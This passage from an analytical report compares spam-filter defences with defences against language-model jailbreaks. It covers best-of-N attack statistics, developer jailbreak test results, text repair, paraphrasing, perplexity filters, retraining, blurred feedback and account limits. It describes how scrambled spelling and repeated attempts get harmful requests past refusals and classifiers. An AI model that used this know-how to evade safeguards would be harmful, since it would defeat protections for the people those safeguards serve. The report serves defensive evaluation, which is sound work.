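The formula works for one request with a fixed p, but p differs greatly between requests. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per attempt of failing on each request in half of a set, and a 0.001% chance on each request in the other half. Putting the average of about 0.5% into the formula gives a 99% chance of failure within 1,000 attempts. But the model would fail on nearly all the requests in the first half and only 1% of those in the second, or about 50% overall.

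*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a reanalysis of Hughes and colleagues' data on 159 requests. Each request followed the formula, but the average across requests rose much more slowly because a small number had extremely low values of p. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request eventually succeeded against it, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

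Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict the results of many attempts from a few. They try each request n times, record the share F that failed at least once, and estimate the share that would fail within a larger number of attempts N:

share failing within N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − F)(n/N)^α

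The researchers estimate α from the same data. It is smaller when more requests have a p close to zero, and failures then accumulate more slowly. For example, if 20% of requests fail within 100 attempts, the formula predicts that 60% will fail within 1,000 attempts when α is 0.3, but only 36% when α is 0.1.

In tests by Feng and colleagues, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also compared two kinds of altered prompt on GPT-4.1-mini. The kind that was less likely to succeed on a single attempt was more likely to have succeeded within fifteen. Ranking weaknesses by single attempts can therefore misjudge which one matters more when a user keeps trying.

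Even for one request, real attempts are not fully independent. All the altered versions are requests for the same thing, so a model that recognises the subject may refuse them all. Extra attempts then add less risk than the formula predicts. They can also add more, because a person can learn from each refusal and change the next attempt. If the operator sets the model to always choose the most likely token, repeating an identical request will usually produce the same reply. A provider can also restrict an account that keeps sending harmful requests, which stops n from growing.

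### What developers report about current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's abilities and safety tests. It covers the attacks most relevant here under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusal training. OpenAI tested Astra without the classifiers it uses in its products, so the results measure the model's own refusals.

One test used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which helps to show whether the training works on attacks it did not include. In another test, the attacker could read Astra's replies and adapt over several turns. As in the formula above, OpenAI counted a series of n attempts as safe only if Astra gave no harmful help in any of them.

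OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The share not refused fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. If attackers had developed these prompts against earlier models, as they had for the fixed set in the system card, the comparison would exaggerate the improvement. The result is still evidence that targeted training can make a model much harder to jailbreak.

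None of this shows how well Astra handles scrambling, because the card's robustness section gives no separate result for altered spelling. A strong average could hide a weakness against one kind of disguise, especially if few of the prompts used it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved both results. The summary of these findings doesn't separate requests by spelling either, but it does show that a newer and more capable model does not always refuse more reliably.

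To measure the effect of scrambling, a developer would need to send the same requests in plain and scrambled spelling, with the other safeguards off, and report how the replies changed with the number of attempts. The developer would also need to count misreadings separately. As with classifiers, the test should include harmless scrambled requests, to check whether the model refuses those too. In Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's test, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful role-play prompt, but it also refused a harmless one.

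### Does reasoning first help?

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. OpenAI states that this helps its models follow safety policies and "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules". The statement doesn't include a comparison of the same model with and without reasoning, so readers can't tell from it how large the effect is or whether it covers respelled requests.

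Refusal training plausibly does hold when a model can reason, because the model can rewrite a scrambled request in ordinary spelling before deciding what to do, much as Bin Safi's models decoded requests first. Some models might do this without instructions, as Qwen3-30B often did with Zhuo and colleagues' disguised arithmetic problems.

Better reading also carries a risk, because a model that would have misread a harmful request and given a useless reply could instead reason its way to the correct reading and give a harmful answer. This rarely happened in Bin Safi's decoding experiment, where specific harmful content appeared in at most 2% of replies for any combination of model and disguise. But those models were far weaker than the best current ones, and they answered a plain version of the request in a separate step. A model that decodes and answers in one chain of reasoning might behave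 differently.

Reasoning doesn't always help a model read scrambled text, as GPT-5.4's results with swapped letters showed. Running the same scrambled requests with reasoning on and off would show which of these effects is larger.

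## Which spam defences work for language models?

Repairing disguised text and training on it both work for language models as they do for email, provided the repair changes only the copy that a guard reads. Treating odd spelling as a warning sign works poorly for language models because ordinary users make so many mistakes. Adding random errors to a filter's decisions slowed people down in a spam experiment, but in a chatbot it would do more harm than good. Quick retraining works against tricks that many people reuse. Limits on accounts should work against people who keep trying, though hardly any published evidence shows how well.

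### One answer instead of a million readers

At Graham's best-case response rate of 15 per million, a spammer needs about 67,000 delivered messages to make one sale. If filters stop 90% of spam, the spammer has to send 670,000 messages, and if they stop 99%, 6.7 million. Even imperfect filters could therefore hurt a spammer's business, and every copy sent gave them another example to train on.

Someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot may need it only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, success takes 100 attempts on average, which is a few hours of typing or a few minutes for a program. The person can then stop, leaving the provider with one record of the spelling that worked, which a content classifier has already labelled harmless.

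Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. One missed spam message is a nuisance, whereas one answer about making a weapon could do serious harm. Wrong refusals are probably less harmful than lost email, since the user learns of the refusal at once and can reword the question. But a chatbot that often refuses badly typed questions would be a poor product, so false positives matter in both settings.

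### Correcting the text first

Spam filters normalised only their own copy of a message. The recipient still got the original, so a bad repair could at worst put the message in the wrong folder. A chatbot's developer can do the same by repairing the text for a guard model and giving the main model the original.

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tested this with a small Polish safety classifier and 520 harmful prompts. Its program replaced look-alike characters, closed gaps between letters, removed repeated letters and turned digits back into letters. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, averaged over five categories of harm. On undisguised prompts, the score was 0.496.

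| Disguise | No repair | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 |

On average, repair recovered about three-quarters of the loss, but only about half when several disguises were combined. WordAdjust also did worse on combinations. Górski and colleagues warn that their test is partly circular, because they wrote both the disguises and the program that reverses them. They did not test scrambling. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test can't measure how often a repair made harmless text look harmful.

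A related task suggests that risk is real. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) examines nine detectors of AI-written text, where a false positive means human writing is labelled as AI-written. Invisible characters raised one detector's false positive rate from 1% to 98.5%, and removing them brought it back to 1%. For look-alike characters, a broad official list caught 98.0% of the substitutions, while a shorter hand-picked list caught only 61.8%. But the broad list increased false positives on clean human text for four of the nine detectors, and the shorter list did so for none.

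Correcting the request before the main model reads it is riskier, because any mistake changes the question. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), three models corrected 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Mistral-7B then answered.

| Corrector | Accuracy, no errors | Accuracy, errors in about a quarter of the words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 44.6% |
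| GPT-3.5 | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| Mistral-7B itself | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.1% | 44.1% |

GPT-3.5's corrections undid the damage from misspellings without lowering scores on clean questions. Mistral's raised scores by 3.0 points on the misspelled questions but lowered them by 3.8 on the clean ones, so they would help overall only if more than about 56% of questions contained that many errors. Llama's lowered scores on both, sometimes by inventing content. These models are old, and a current one would presumably correct text much better. But a developer who wants a cheap corrector will choose a small model, and Wang and colleagues also failed to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters to correct text.

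Paraphrasing goes further than correcting spelling because a model rewords the whole request. Researchers proposed it in 2023 as a defence against attacks that add unreadable strings of characters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven defences on six open models, using unsafe requests in ordinary spelling. When the models paraphrased requests before answering, five of the six let more unsafe requests through than with no defence. Llama-3.1-8B let through 31.5%, up from 7.5%. Perhaps the paraphrases softened the wording that would have triggered a refusal.

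Paraphrasing also made Llama less useful. Its arithmetic accuracy fell from 81% to 64%, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 75% to 18%, probably because the rewritten requests left out details.

Paraphrasing has a less clear effect on harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues found that it made Llama refuse slightly fewer safe but alarming-sounding prompts. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of defences that used the same model, it raised refusals of safe prompts from 8.0% to 33.2%. The two studies may have used different instructions for paraphrasing. In both, more unsafe requests got through.

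Paraphrasing also delays the reply. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that the main model can't start until the paraphrase is ready. A classifier can run at the same time as the main model, and the system can discard the reply if the classifier flags the request.

These results favour using simple, predictable rules to repair the guard's copy of the text. None of the studies measured whether paraphrasing scrambled requests restores refusals, which is where paraphrasing would help most. Bin Safi's decoding experiment suggests that it could, if the model decodes scrambled text well.

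### Odd spelling as a warning sign

Graham's filter could treat "V1agra" as almost certain proof of spam because none of his correspondents wrote it. A misspelling is weaker evidence of abuse in a chatbot prompt because ordinary users often make them. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real user inputs contain typing errors or grammatical noise.

The estimate comes from Wang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 examine 500 inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Their 40% also includes inputs with unrelated content, so the share with spelling mistakes is at most 40%. The sample is small and its users may not be typical, but the true share is unlikely to be tiny.

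A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose 20% of harmless requests contain a misspelling, and every scrambled harmful request does. A misspelling then multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by

1 / 0.20 = 5

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a misspelling raises the odds that a request is harmful from 1:999 to about 5:999, so roughly 199 of every 200 misspelled requests are still harmless. A message with every long word scrambled is much rarer than one with a typo, so a detector that measured how much of the text was altered would do better than one that only checked for misspellings.

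The best-known detector of odd text for language models is the perplexity filter, which researchers proposed in 2023. It uses a language model to calculate how predictable a request is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Scrambling splits familiar words into improbable tokens, which raises the perplexity, and the filter rejects any text above a threshold. Typing errors, unusual names and slang also raise the perplexity.

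In Zhang and colleagues' test, the six models refused between 43% and 45% of 1,000 ordinary user questions with a perplexity filter, compared with no more than 3% without it. The filter blocked far fewer of the carefully written test prompts, presumably because they had fewer mistakes. It had almost no effect on unsafe requests in plain spelling, which it was never meant to catch.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend simple filters of this kind for general-purpose assistants, because they hardly affected accuracy on standard tests. That advice is hard to reconcile with a filter refusing more than four in ten ordinary questions. The tests consist of edited text, so they miss these refusals, which are the filter's main drawback.

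A perplexity filter's threshold can be less strict, but *SecurityLingua* (2025) reports that one such filter still wrongly rejected about 8% of queries, 160 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its classifiers. The filter can also be slow. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that it added about 0.9 seconds to a query containing 64 example exchanges.

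Odd spelling is more useful as a reason for a second check than as a reason to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues built a system in which a small classifier screened every conversation and sent about 10% to a larger one that needed three times as much compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the system averages 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units. The system can tolerate false positives from the small classifier because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. A developer could let scrambled spelling trigger that check too, without refusing anyone for a typo.

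Such checks now add little to computing costs. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first published system added 23.7%, whereas the company says the later one adds roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to decide which conversations a slower reasoning model should assess. It sometimes lets the reply go ahead during the check to avoid a delay, but a harmful answer may then reach the user before the check finishes.

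### Whose writing looks suspicious?

A filter's false positive rate can be much higher than its average for people who don't write standard English. The best evidence concerns dialect. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than posts in standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English, a dialect associated with Mexican Americans, 28 percentage points more often than their standard English versions.

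Programs that correct text can also mishandle dialect spellings. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives the example of "ion", an informal spelling of "I don't". A dictionary check would accept it as the word for a charged particle, and a wrong correction could remove the negation from the sentence.

Raising a classifier's threshold for everyone is a poor solution. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that making a classifier less sensitive to a dialect also gives its speakers less protection from real abuse. The classifier needs both harmless and harmful examples in that dialect to tell the two apart.

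None of these studies tested people writing in a second language or people with dyslexia. Wang and colleagues' results are slightly reassuring about grammar, because grammatical mistakes reduced Mistral's accuracy less than typing errors did. But this shows only that the model could still answer, and a guard might respond differently. Dyslexic spelling is a greater concern because it can include letters in the wrong order, which a scrambling detector would look for. A developer could check for this problem by running the detector on harmless text by dyslexic writers and comparing its false positive rate with the rate for other writers.

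### Training on altered text

Learned spam filters were trained on real examples of disguised spam that users had marked. They also learned to tolerate ordinary typing errors, which appeared in users' own correspondence. Developers of LLM content classifiers have fewer real examples of disguised requests, so they usually write a program to generate them.

Training a classifier on altered text works fairly well, as David and colleagues' retrained probe showed. When Górski and colleagues added altered text to the training data of three Polish classifiers, scores on ordinary prompts rose by 0.010 and 0.053 for two and fell by 0.013 for the third. This defence adds no delay once the classifier is in use.

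The order of steps matters if a developer uses both training and repair. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of detecting AI-written text, found that cleaning the training data removed the altered examples the classifier needed to learn from. Training on the raw text and cleaning only the text the classifier receives in use worked better.

*Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) compared training a model on text with errors to correcting the errors first, and concluded that each does better in some situations. *ReCAST* (2026) combines the two for Chinese text messages. During training, the classifier also learns to find and restore the disguised parts. In use, it labels the disguised message directly, without a separate repair step.

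A guard that handles misspelled text well can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. HerBERT, the small Polish guard whose performance dropped least in Krasnodębska and colleagues' test, did much worse on real traffic. Górski and colleagues cite a test on 3,000 user prompts in which only 31.6% of HerBERT's alerts were correct, compared with 11.4% for a small Qwen guard and 77.7% for Bielik Guard, whose developers ran the test. Only a few percent of the prompts were harmful, so even a moderate false positive rate produced more false alarms than correct alerts.

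### Retraining on new cases

A new misspelling probably got past Graham's filter about twice per recipient before the filter counted it as spam. To learn that quickly, the filter needed repeated copies and a user who marked them as spam.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests sent to chatbots from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own earlier decisions, without new human labels, cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as having people label everything.

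The result depends on people reusing the same jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues studied general-purpose jailbreaks, texts that people shared online and combined with many different questions. They took many of them from a website's archives and chose the popular ones more often, so the same texts were likely to reach the detector repeatedly. They left out jailbreaks written for a single question and assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

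Scrambling falls somewhere in between, because each request can have a new spelling but the method stays the same. A classifier can learn that method, much as POPFile did with its pseudowords. But if the detector misses a disguise from the start, it labels those requests harmless, adds them to its training data and becomes more confident in the mistake.

Piet and colleagues look for such cases by separating a suspected jailbreak from its question, attaching it to other questions known to be harmful, and checking whether a model answers. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new attacks that the detector had missed. It would be harder to apply to scrambling, because the disguise is in the words of the question and a program would have to scramble the known questions in the same way.

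Fast retraining can make a system less useful to ordinary users. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested several ways of adapting to a new jailbreak from a few examples. These methods substantially reduced the jailbreak's success rate but generally increased refusals of harmless queries. Each update therefore needs a fresh test on harmless text, including text with ordinary mistakes.

### Hiding or blurring feedback

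Spammers usually couldn't tell which messages had reached an inbox, so it was hard for them to learn what a personal filter would accept. Chatbot users can see within seconds whether a prompt was blocked or refused. An experiment on email filters suggests that this feedback matters.

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people online for *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* and asked them to rewrite spam to get past a filter. Each task allowed twenty submissions, the first five for practice. After each submission, participants learned whether the filter had blocked it and how many points it had earned. Blocked messages earned none, and the others earned more the closer they stayed to the original. Participants received between $1 and $5 per task, depending on their best score.

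Half the design concerned noise in the filter's decisions. The filter worked normally for some tasks and reversed 10% of its decisions at random for others. Participants did not know which version they had.

| | Normal filter | 10% of decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.87 | 20.29 |
| Submissions blocked | 77% | 82% |

The effect on participants was larger than the change from 77% to 82% suggests. If a filter would normally block a share f of messages, reversing 10% of its decisions changes that to

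0.9f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.8f

If 77% of submissions to the noisy filter should have been blocked, as with the normal filter, the noise would have lowered the share actually blocked to about 72%. That share was 82%, so about 90% should have been blocked. Only 10% of submissions to the noisy filter were therefore good enough to pass, compared with about 23% of those to the normal one. The noise made it much harder to learn what worked, but it also let some bad attempts through. By the same arithmetic, about half the messages that passed the noisy filter did so by mistake.

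Over 45% of participants' edits were replacements that changed a character or two, while less than 3% were synonyms. Misspelling was a sensible choice because the filter used a list of only 500 words and was never retrained on the submissions, and there were no customers whom the misspellings might put off. Ke and colleagues also found that messages were harder to disguise when more of their words were on the filter's list. The participants were not spammers, and a determined attacker could make far more than twenty attempts.

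The same noise would be disastrous in a chatbot guard. A guard that wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests without the noise would refuse about 10% with it. It would also let through a tenth of the harmful requests it recognised, so someone who repeated a request 22 times would have a 90% chance of getting it through at least once. That single success may be all a chatbot user needs, whereas a spammer gains little from getting one message through.

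*ADS-C* (2026), which is about protecting classifiers from copying, notes that anyone can also remove the noise by sending the same input many times and combining the responses. If 10% of decisions are wrong at random, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. Making the noise depend on the input prevents this, since the same request always gets the same decision. But some harmless requests would then always fail, and changing one letter would probably be enough to get a new decision.

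Some newer proposals avoid random errors. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) alters the scores a classifier returns to mislead a program searching for a weakness, while keeping the classifier's decisions correct. This could have helped a service like Perspective, which returned a score for every attempt. Chatbots usually show only a reply or a refusal, which gives this defence less information to alter.

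*Fool's Gold* (2026) mentions other systems that give suspected attackers false replies. A false reply would be dangerous if the suspicion were wrong, because a user with bad spelling might believe it. Withholding the reason for a refusal is less harmful, but it still leaves an honest user guessing what to change.

### Accounts, limits and bans

Filters caught much of the misspelled spam by checking who sent it and where its links led. A chatbot request has no suspicious headers and usually no link, but the provider has an account history, which can include all of a user's past requests, even refused ones. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend rate limits and abuse monitoring against ordinary attackers, and slowing down or flagging unusual query patterns from attackers who adapt to each response. They don't report how well any of these measures works.

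Suppose a provider suspends an account after twenty attempts at a harmful request. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts gives the user about a 2% chance of getting an answer before the suspension, compared with 63% over a thousand attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance, the user's chance of getting an answer before the suspension is about 88%. Account limits therefore work well only if other safeguards keep the chance per attempt low.

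When Anthropic's testers tried the system with two classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues recorded five serious failures in 569,000 queries, or one in about 114,000. Finding one took 33 hours on average. This is encouraging because anyone who works that hard on an ordinary account leaves a long record for the provider to notice. But these testers wanted a method that would work on several questions, and a person with only one question may need far fewer attempts.

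People can also open new accounts, just as spammers changed addresses. Someone who downloads an open model doesn't need an account and, as *Fool's Gold* notes, can discard any defences outside the model.

Banning a user requires better evidence than refusing a single request, because false positives add up. If a user sends 5,000 harmless requests a year, about 14 a day, a guard with a false positive rate of 0.05% will flag 2.5 of them on average. If the flags are random, the user has a 46% chance of getting at least three, so a rule of three strikes a year would ban almost half of such users. In practice, people who write in dialect or spell badly would be flagged more often. A provider can reduce the risk by counting only flags that occur close together and having a person read the requests before closing an account.

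### The defences compared

| Defence | Result against spam | Result for language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the text | Lee and Ng's program restored 93.8% of disguised words | Repair recovered about three-quarters of a guard's loss in Górski and colleagues' test; paraphrasing let more unsafe requests through in five of six models | A bad correction can change the question the model answers |
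| Treating odd spelling as a warning | Sharma and Lewis's detector halved missed spam | A perplexity filter refused about 44% of ordinary questions in Zhang and colleagues' test | Harmless requests contain many mistakes |
| Training on altered text | Reused misspellings became strong evidence of spam | David and colleagues recovered 8.4 of the 12.0 points that typing errors had cost a probe | Developers have to generate most of the examples |
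| Retraining quickly | A new spelling got past Graham's filter about twice per recipient | Weekly retraining cut missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% in Piet and colleagues' test | A request written for one question leaves few copies |
| Blurring feedback | Average scores fell from 26.87 to 20.29 in Ke and colleagues' experiment | No direct test; the same noise would refuse about 10% of harmless requests | One wrong decision can give away the answer |
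| Judging the sender | Defences such as sender and link checks caught over 99% of Microsoft's 2026 campaign without relying on its hidden characters | Recommended, but hardly measured | The provider has the account's history, but the user may need only a few attempts |
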